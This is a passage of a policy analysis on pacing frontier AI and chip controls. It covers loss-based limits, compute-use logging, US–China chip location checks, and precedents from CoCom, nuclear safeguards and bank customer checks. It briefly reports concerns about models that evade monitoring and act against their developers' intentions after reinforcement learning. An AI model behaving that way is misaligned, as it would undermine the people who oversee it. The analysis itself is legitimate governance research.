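A lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gave each correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI used natural logarithms.

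Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called on 30 November for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each increase.

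Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but objected that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

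*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan used OpenAI's models as examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that a company could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And if developers could not improve pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

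Kaplan would keep measuring loss but add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This list is better because it covers the abilities that make a model dangerous, but the added items are harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

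An outsider cannot learn any of these scores by checking a chip registry or monitoring a power cable. An evaluator has to run the model on text or tasks that its developer could not prepare for, and confirm that it is the same model the company uses. OpenAI measured its loss on private code, so other companies cannot repeat the test. Trusted execution environments could prove which model an evaluator tested, if engineers solve the security problems that also affect proof of what code ran.

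Another proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would limit what developers use their compute for. Each company would log all its chips' time and publish the share spent on improving AI capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when the company slows down, and most of its compute then goes to serving customers. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, since companies would otherwise relabel their research.

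Dean and Larsen do not think basic logs would be reliable if companies tried to cheat, but they estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. At the Texas laboratory, 6% of compute would be 6,000 H100s, enough for seven runs of 10^25 FLOP each per year. The auditors would also need an independent count of the laboratory's chips, because a company could keep its published share low by leaving some hardware out of the log.

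## Whether framing the tools around adversaries limits their later use

American politicians built or proposed most of these tools to keep computing power from China, but a global safety agreement would probably need China's cooperation. The fifth premise of the groundwork argument is that building the tools for competition does not ruin the chances of using them for safety. People who doubt it usually blame the adversary framing, in which officials justify and write the rules as a defence against named rivals.

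### Motive, text and design

"Framing" can refer to the motive that supporters offer to win votes, to the legal text, or to the design of the tool.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, and its motive is openly adversarial. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, opens its case for the bill with Senator Tom Cotton's stated aim of "keeping advanced AI chips out of the hands of the Chinese Communists". But the March 2026 version applies to chips sent to any foreign country, including Britain, and does not specify who would run the checks.

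The text of the November rule on rented compute is adversarial. Whether a data centre needs a licence depends partly on the home countries of its tenants' parent companies. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software has no list of enemy countries, but its design gives one American company control of the system. A foreign government may object to that control even if it accepts the rules.

Officials can change the motive for an old rule by giving new reasons for it. BIS can amend a regulation fairly quickly, but changing a statute requires a vote in both chambers of Congress. Changing a tool's design might require only a software update, or it might require new chips, which would take years to replace the old ones.

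Support for a tool is also unreliable when it depends on a motive that can easily change. In 2025, when the White House was loosening the export controls, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense as a policy lever only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this "may not exist for much longer". Concern about China has since returned, but a safety regulator that relied on that concern would have nearly lost its tool for reasons unrelated to safety.

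### Trust and the H20 episode

China objected to chip tracking before the United States had required any. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks to keep chips out of "countries of concern". That month the government also allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip in China. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and provide supporting documents. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

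Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. The regulator published no evidence of either, and no committee had yet approved the Chip Security Act. According to Transformer, the bill appears to have fuelled the Chinese concerns.

It is hard to tell how sincere those concerns were. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and a security scare would help with that. Even if the regulator mostly wanted an excuse, American lawmakers had supplied one. A future American negotiator who proposed the same technology as a neutral safety measure would have to explain why Congress first wanted it.

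The Chinese embassy responded differently to the defence bill a year later. In the remarks that Chow quotes, its spokesperson, Liu Chang, did not mention surveillance or backdoors. Liu rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the bill, called on the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and warned about damage to global supply chains.

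The two complaints need different remedies. If China fears that a chip contains a hidden feature, its engineers could inspect the hardware and software. Inspection won't resolve an objection to a law that singles out Chinese companies, but applying the same duty to everyone might. China would still object to a ban on sales, however Congress worded it.

Supporters of verification reply that it does not require trust between governments. The proposals for neutral data centres and hardware that both sides can inspect assume that each side will cheat if it can. Timing checks need little trust in the chip's owner, because the owner cannot make a signal travel faster. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that such a check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip".

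This is a good answer to the technical worry as long as the tool is designed that way, but the existing tools are not. An American company wrote Fleet Intelligence, and American officials would use the results in audits. Burga's assurance also comes from an American expert, as did the claims about mature tracking technology that the Chinese regulator cited against Nvidia.

Distrust of this kind extends beyond Beijing. Critics have compared location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for a backdoor into encrypted communications. Transformer also describes a worry that foreign governments will turn to Huawei if they distrust tracked American chips. Nvidia could lose customers over a tracking feature even if the feature did nothing harmful, so its opposition to the bill makes commercial sense.

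### Leverage and Chinese chips

Export controls give Chinese developers a reason to use domestic chips, which American registries and location checks do not cover. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. It also reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. If those countries begin buying Chinese chips too, the United States will have less to withhold from them.

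The reply is that American chips are still scarce and valuable, so access to them can be used in bargaining. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. Even if Huawei tripled its output, it could meet only a third of that demand. A statement from the hawkish advocacy group FDD Action, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), cites a former US official's estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

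Both groups wanted Congress to pass the bill and had reason to stress China's weakness. Huawei's output may also have grown since the first estimate. Still, Chinese companies' behaviour suggests the shortage is real. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that they were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington could tighten the rules.

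Eight days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could buy with a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that he attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably "many years behind".

These reports are consistent if Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips more than their government wants them to have the chips. The leverage would then be weaker than the shortage suggests. The companies would gladly accept an offer of chips, but they can't sign a treaty, so an American negotiator would be making the offer to officials in Beijing, who have already accepted slower progress in exchange for a domestic industry.

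The argument about lost leverage applies more to refusing chips than to checking where they are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let American companies export more, because BIS could approve sales it would otherwise refuse for fear of diversion. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about "swing states", countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Location checks presented as a way to get chips could therefore slow the move to Chinese hardware.

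The Chip Security Act's location checks are part of a congressional package that includes two measures aimed more directly at denying access. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over advanced chip exports. In July its Senate version included an 18-month ban on sending chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells to countries like China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese officials would therefore have little reason to see the location checks as an offer of access.

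### Racing

If politicians justify controls as a way to win a race, they may later find it harder to defend an agreement that slows both sides down. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary supporting the Chip Security Act, argues that computing power decides the "winners and losers" of an AI arms race. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the same argument and puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 75% and China's at 15%.

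Suppose both governments agreed to limit training runs to 10^26 FLOP. A laboratory in Texas with 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 29 days, and a Chinese laboratory with a fifth as many chips would need about 145 days. The American laboratory could use its fivefold advantage to train more models than its rival, but not larger ones.

Someone who supported chip tracking because of catastrophic risk would see this as the purpose of the agreement, while someone who wanted to preserve the American lead would see the United States giving up most of what the tracking was meant to protect. Both could have voted for the same bill, and their disagreement would appear only when a government tried to use the tool for mutual restraint.

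A lead could also make restraint easier. A country that is a year ahead can pause for six months to test its models without falling behind, while one that is level with its rival may feel it can't pause at all. This is a reasonable safety argument for export controls, but it requires the leader to be willing to use some of the lead for safety. Neither the bills nor the groups' published arguments for them include such a commitment.

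Fear of falling behind China has reportedly already shortened the US government's early access to new American models. An agreement that also bound China would reduce that fear. However, a politician who has told voters that victory depends on having more chips would still have to explain why the United States should stop using some of its own.

Bessent's comments after the November summit suggest that officials can separate competition with China from commitments the two countries share. He said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that both countries' commitment to human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". However, a military commander can keep a human in charge without giving up any chips, so this example is weak evidence that the same officials would accept a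 limit on compute.

### Who would support the same tool at home

The Chip Security Act has supporters who would disagree about much else in AI policy. Its original House sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. FDD Action, whose stated mission includes damaging America's adversaries, supports it. So does the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for warning in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction.

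The safety group's public case for the bill is nearly the same as the hawks'. It covers the Chinese military, the surveillance of Uyghurs, smuggling to Russia and Iran, and America's lead in the AI race. It compares selling China chips with selling it F-35 fighter aircraft. It does not mention models that escape human control or the possibility of an American laboratory building one.

This may be a sensible way to win votes. The group can believe that tracking would reduce catastrophic risk and still choose the arguments most likely to persuade a Republican senator. But those arguments give the senator no reason to support the same checks on chips in Texas. FDD Action wants to stop chips from reaching unauthorised countries and users, and that aim doesn't cover an American company running its own chips in its own building.

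Companies that sell location technology would have a different interest, because a mandate would bring them customers whatever Congress's reasons for it. A domestic mandate would bring more, since the Texas laboratory alone has about as many chips as Fleet Intelligence covered when Nvidia announced its new requirement. Vendors would therefore be useful allies for a domestic safety bill, though they would presumably care less about whether the data could support an agreement with China.

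Nvidia already has much of the technology, but a former congressional staff member quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) considered it the biggest opponent of both the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The Information Technology Industry Council, which includes Nvidia, argues that the measures could undermine American competitiveness and complicate export policy. Nvidia's concern about foreign customers would matter less for a purely domestic rule. Its customers among the largest American laboratories and cloud companies would probably object instead, because they would have to open their own records.

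Some hawks might support one part of a domestic system, a register of chip sales, because it would help investigators trace chips that smugglers buy inside the United States and ship abroad illegally. A safety regulator could also use the register to find out who owns chips and where they are. But the need to trace smuggled chips would not justify asking lawful American owners what they are training, which is information the export tools already lack.

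Supporters of the adversary framing can reply that a tool with a narrow purpose is better than no tool. The House voted overwhelmingly for the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, while none of the federal safety bills described earlier has become law. A campaign that insisted from the start on checks for everyone might have failed to secure any.

At the state level, California and New York have both adopted laws aimed at AI risk without relying on fear of China. Safety concerns can therefore win legislators' votes, but they have not yet led to a requirement for anyone to track chips. In Congress, only the adversary framing currently seems able to produce such a requirement.

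Later use of the tools therefore depends a great deal on how supporters write the text once they have the votes. A member of Congress can make a speech about China and still vote for a duty that applies to every chip above a certain performance level. Extending that duty later would mean deleting the phrase that limits it to foreign countries, which is simpler than replacing a system built around lists of Chinese parent companies, though supporters would still have the difficulty of finding a majority for the change.

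### The test in late 2026

In November 2026 an espionage scandal increased support for the chip bills while Washington and Beijing were discussing AI risks. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. On 12 November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting China's access to the technology (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

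The bills predate the scandal, which mainly made them harder to oppose. They had been heading for the Senate's defence bill since July, and The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache* reports that White House officials gave congressional staff feedback on the export measures in late October. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that supports the bills, told The Straits Times that siding with Nvidia against Congress would now be damaging for the White House.

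This is some evidence that competition gets tools built, which is part of the groundwork argument. But an accusation of spying has nothing to do with how dangerous an AI model is. Members who voted for location checks because of the accusation would have no particular reason to keep them if relations with China improved, or to extend them to American companies if models became more dangerous.

Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments kept talking. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), news of the first official AI dialogue of Trump's second term came on 21 July, within a week of reports that the three bills would be added to the defence bill. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the governments afterwards published separate accounts of what they had agreed.

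China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The list also covers tariffs, drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo, but it does not mention compute, chips or export controls.

The White House's passage on AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical and does not mention them either, but it calls the technology "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list says "AI" throughout. This difference is trivial, but an agreement on large training runs would need both governments to accept exact definitions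 of a chip, a cluster and a FLOP.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the November rule on rented compute took effect. The Commerce Department had announced the rule that Monday. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Xinhua (2026) reports in *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control.

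Bessent described the clearest commitment in a CNBC interview, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that this appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. In the same interview, Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on which chips China could buy and that the United States had curtailed remote access, but AsiaOne reports no agreement with China on either.

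None of the agreed language on AI published so far mentions compute or a way to verify its use. The governments may have started with easier subjects. An incident channel needs little more than contact details and some agreement about when to call, while limits on compute would require inspections that neither country has accepted.

They also seem to have deliberately kept chips apart from cooperation. In May they set up a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says the board deals with "non-sensitive goods" and leaves semiconductors, AI and export controls "outside the room". This separation may have helped the AI talks continue despite the new rule and the scandal, which Bessent said did not come up between the leaders.

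Washington and Beijing can therefore discuss AI safety despite adversarial chip controls, so the strong version of the trust argument, that China would refuse to cooperate at all, looks wrong. But talks can continue during a dispute over chips because they leave chips out, and a compute agreement would have to cover them. The two leaders were next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, around the time Congress expected to finish the defence bill.

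### One network of servers, run in two ways

Landmark servers, which send random numbers to chips and time their signed replies, illustrate the effect of design. An American company could run them, or the United States and China could run them jointly, using the same basic method.

| | Run by an American company | Run jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the random number | The company | Each government, on its own server |
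| Who times the reply | The company | Both governments, separately |
| Chips covered | American chips sent abroad | Declared chips in both countries |
| Who sees the results | The company, and BIS during audits | Both governments, perhaps only as pass or fail |
| What China has to trust | The servers and the chips' secret keys | The chips' secret keys |

The company-run network is good enough for export enforcement. BIS needs to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia has gone to China. It can inspect the company if it doubts the records, and it does not need China to accept the results.

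Under a safety agreement, China might want proof that 100,000 chips were at a declared site in Texas, where inspectors could check their use. If an American company ran the only server in Dallas, it could cheat by sending the random number early to chips at a secret site in Alaska, about 4,900 km away. The chips could sign the number and return their replies before the test began. An honest test of those chips would take at least 49 milliseconds, but the company could release the stored replies after 2 milliseconds and report that the chips were within 200 km of Dallas.

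A Chinese server in the same building would prevent this, because its operators would choose their own number, keep it secret until the test, and time the reply on their own clock. If the American server recorded 2 milliseconds and the Chinese one recorded 60, officials from both countries could repeat the test together. The United States would need the same arrangement, with its own servers near China's declared data centres.

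The extra servers would be cheap. Transformer cites an estimate that a worldwide network might need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. Twice that many would cost $5 million to $25 million a year, and renting existing cloud servers could cost less. Chips would need software that responds to servers run by more than one operator, and BIS could ask for this now without involving China. If Nvidia's first version responded only to Nvidia's own servers, a later software update could probably fix that.

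The secret keys are harder to share. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia's keys are on the chip and difficult to remove, which protects against a dishonest owner but doesn't reassure a foreign government that suspects the manufacturer of keeping copies. With a copied key, a computer in Dallas could sign for a chip in Alaska, and the Chinese server would record a genuine-looking reply. Washington would have the same doubts about Huawei's keys. Chips could generate their own keys through a process both countries had inspected, but if existing chips can't do this securely, the agreement would have to wait for new ones.

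Congress would also have to change the legal text, since the Chip Security Act would not cover chips that stay in Texas, and let Chinese officials install and maintain equipment in Dallas. Members who had voted for location checks to beat China would have to defend that access to the voters they had persuaded.

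## Earlier controls that changed purpose

Governments have changed the purpose of such controls before. After the Cold War, Western countries replaced an embargo on the Soviet bloc with an arrangement that Russia joined. Nuclear inspections spread while the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals. American banks began keeping records to help catch tax evaders, and the government later used the same system to look for terrorists. All three cases are relevant to the third premise of the groundwork argument, that governments can redirect enforcement tools at an acceptable cost. The first two are also relevant to the fifth, that building tools for competition does not make them unusable for safety.

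### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" not based on a treaty. It eventually had 17 members, which agreed on lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to notify the others, and any of them could block the sale.

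The embargo had gaps despite the veto. During the détente of the 1970s, members requested thousands of exceptions a year. In the 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg broke the rules by selling the Soviets machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

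American officials also tried to use the embargo for other purposes. Some in the State Department wanted to relax it to encourage the Soviets to accept arms control, and a safety negotiator might do something close to this with controls on AI chips. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that CoCom's other members refused to let the embargo be used as a political instrument, and companies complained that they could not plan around controls that Washington kept imposing and lifting.

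CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. In July 1996, 33 countries, including Russia, completed its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. By the Arrangement's own account, CoCom's members kept using its lists in their national controls until they could agree on a successor. The Arrangement's founding text (1996) states that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". The Arrangement's stated purpose is to prevent destabilising build-ups of weapons anywhere.

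Much of the technical work carried over. Lipson's *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (1999) traces Wassenaar's lists and administrative methods to its predecessor, CoCom. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's nuclear list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate club of nuclear exporters. Wolf and Weinstein note that until recently the export controls of America's allies covered little or nothing beyond what Wassenaar and three similar groups had listed.

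Wassenaar members gave up their veto over each other's exports. If one member refuses a sale, another can still make it and only has to tell the others within 60 days. In 1999 the United States proposed banning this practice, known as undercutting. Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006).

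This is mixed evidence for the third premise. Governments could easily reuse the lists and procedures, but they lost the power to stop a sale once they no longer had a common enemy. If the same happened to chip controls, a safety regulator might inherit a good registry but have no way to withhold chips.

CoCom's members had begun turning it towards non-proliferation before it closed, but Lipson writes that its Cold War associations hindered this change. Its successor needed a new name and open membership. The United States still opposed Russia's entry because of Russian arms sales to Iran, while European governments would not start without Russia. They settled the dispute in June 1995, when Russia agreed to sign no new arms contracts with Iran. Lipson also cites a report that Russia wanted to use other members' refusals to export as sales leads. The same risk would arise if rivals shared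 a registry of chip buyers.

Russia's membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, shows that a former target can accept controls that grew out of an embargo. But Russia joined after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it wanted Western technology and better relations. An AI agreement would need China's cooperation while its rivalry with the United States continues, so CoCom only weakly supports the fifth premise.

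Wassenaar's record since the rivalry with Russia returned is even less encouraging. It decides by consensus, so any member can block changes to its control lists. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in 2026 that Russia had been using this power to veto new items. Members have discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers at Wassenaar, then adopted them separately. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes the separate controls that members introduced in 2024 as an early step towards a new group, possibly without Russia. China applied to join Wassenaar in the 2000s, but its application stalled over concerns about its exports.

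### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspections began largely as a condition of export. In the 1950s the United States supplied reactors and fuel to friendly countries under agreements that let American inspectors check for military use. It later handed much of this work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. This is the best precedent for Avellar and Grunewald's hope that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for international monitoring.

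The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned these separate deals into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. In return, they can obtain nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Members may export nuclear material and equipment to these countries only under safeguards, so a government that refuses inspection has trouble buying what it needs. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would copy this link between inspection and access to exports.

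The inspections rest on bookkeeping. A country declares its material, each facility records what enters and leaves, and inspectors measure what is there. They use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. For each period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The same calculation would work for chips. Suppose the laboratory in Texas starts the year with 100,000 H100s, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000. If inspectors then count 112,000, 3,000 are missing, enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 97 days. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly, while some plutonium always sticks to pipes and equipment.

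Inspectors can account for all the nuclear material a country declares and still miss material it hides. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the declared material and found no diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at the same centre that routine inspections did not cover. Inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

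The discovery changed both inspections and export controls. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, not just the exported items, and to control more dual-use equipment. Lipson adds that alarm about Iraq helped persuade governments to replace CoCom instead of simply abolishing it.

In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol for countries to sign. A country that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear industry, including factories that make enrichment equipment but hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear work can decline it.

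An AI agreement that inspected only declared data centres would repeat the original mistake, and inspectors would have fewer ways to correct it. Ansari points out that chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot find them as they can nuclear material. Swabs would not help, because a training run leaves no chemical trace. Inspectors would depend more on sales records, electricity use, satellites and informants.

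Al Ramiah and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson. They consider the nuclear system the most successful model for preventing catastrophic misuse of a technology, and credit the IAEA with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment work in the early 2000s. But an Iranian opposition group had publicly revealed the Natanz enrichment site in 2002, which suggests that inspectors also need tips from insiders. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add challenge inspections, borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let one member state demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site in another.

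The nuclear history appears to strongly support the fifth premise. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly promoted the treaty, and both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. They cooperated despite their rivalry because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

However, the two superpowers were mostly agreeing to control other countries. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and exempts them from the inspections it imposes on everyone else. When Washington and Moscow first limited their own arsenals in the early 1970s, they relied on satellites and other intelligence to verify compliance because the Soviets objected to inspections on their territory, as Belfield notes. They did not agree to detailed inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987.

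Ansari says nuclear governance moved from US–Soviet agreements to the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty, and infers that AI governance should also grow in layers, from domestic rules to bilateral enforcement and then a multilateral treaty. The two superpowers did set up a hotline in 1963, but the treaty came before the first limits on their own weapons. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so those countries would have to start by limiting themselves, the step that took the superpowers longest. An agreement that copied the treaty's exemption for nuclear-weapon states would not cover the laboratory in Texas.

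### Bank customer checks

Customer checks at banks are the closest parallel to customer checks at cloud companies. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because it worried that Americans were using cash and secret foreign accounts to evade taxes and hide the proceeds of crime. The Act let the Treasury require banks to keep records useful in tax and criminal investigations. Banks also had to report cash transactions above $10,000.

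Congress and the Treasury expanded the system over the next three decades. In 1986 Congress made money laundering a federal crime and banned customers from splitting transactions to avoid reports. In the 1990s banks also had to start reporting suspicious activity. By 2001 they had compliance departments, and the Treasury had an office that collected and analysed their reports.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, added intelligence work against international terrorism to the stated purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act. It also required the Treasury to set minimum standards for verifying the identity of new customers. Banks had until October 2003 to comply with the resulting rule, about two years after the Act became law, even though the staff and reporting channels were already in place.

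Almost all of the old system carried over, which supports the third premise. The main loss was privacy, because intelligence agencies gained access to information that banks had collected for tax and criminal cases. A safety regulator that took over cloud customer records would face the same privacy objection, and it would be better if the law defined the regulator's purposes and limits from the start.

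But the Bank Secrecy Act covered American banks and their American customers from the beginning, so Congress only had to add a purpose. To use the November 2026 rule on rented compute for safety, the government would also have to extend it to American customers. That would be the hardest step, because American customers have more political influence than foreign ones.

The United States has recently moved in the opposite direction on reporting company ownership. A 2021 law required many small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, partly to make it harder for criminals to hide behind shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies and kept the duty only for certain foreign ones. A later administration can therefore use regulation to remove most of a domestic reporting duty created by statute.

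The bank history does not test the fifth premise directly, because the US did not create the checks to compete with another country. The international standards offer some evidence. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight drug-money laundering, and the task force began to cover terrorist financing in 2001. Members adopt common standards and review each other's compliance without a formal treaty. China joined in 2007, so rivals can agree on customer checks, although in this case the checks targeted conduct that both China and the US already treated as criminal.

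Ansari reports that Lennart Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies to banks because customers have to go through both to do something the government regulates. They suggest the Task Force as a model for coordinating oversight of compute. They warn that developers could split their work, as money launderers split deposits. According to one analysis Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory have been hidden as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

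Ansari's main objection is that developers who own their chips avoid such checks, while someone who wants to move a large sum usually needs a bank. A bank can also see the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, so it learns more than a cloud company does from a count of rented chips.

The penalties also differ greatly. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the US Treasury's record $1.3 billion penalty against TD Bank, which gives other banks a strong reason to check their customers. The maximum fine under the abandoned rule on reporting training runs was $10,000.

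### Where AI chips differ

Private ownership makes nuclear-style inspections harder to arrange for AI chips. Governments own or closely license most nuclear facilities, so they can declare the sites and admit inspectors. AI chips belong to many companies, which can resell them and have valuable secrets to protect. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. AI developers could make the same argument about their model weights.

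Chips also go out of date much faster than nuclear material. This strengthens the threat to withhold them, but it requires frequent changes to control lists, which CoCom struggled to make. In the 1980s, for example, the US Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in shops. As algorithms improve, old chips can remain dangerous after they stop being competitive, so a safety registry would have to track chips that an export agency might no longer care about.

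Governments have no agreed list of dangerous uses of AI. The nuclear treaty forbids making a bomb, and the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can't rule out that a country has made one. For AI, even the EU and California use different thresholds for extra scrutiny. Belfield replies that testing models could help show which ones are dangerous and help governments agree. It may, but inspectors would need an agreed limit before they could say anyone had broken it.

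One country's dominance makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder for others to accept. Belfield points out that 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. American companies design most of the leading chips. The United States can therefore threaten to cut off supply more credibly than any single nuclear exporter could, but other governments would have to accept a system that the United States could use against them. Lipson lists resentment of American domination among the reasons CoCom's members decided to close it.

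That dominance may also be temporary. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology despite CoCom, and fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at absorbing and spreading that technology. Chinese companies are much better at both. The nuclear system took 40 years to get from the IAEA's founding to the Additional Protocol, and an AI agreement that relied on control of chip supply would probably have far less time.
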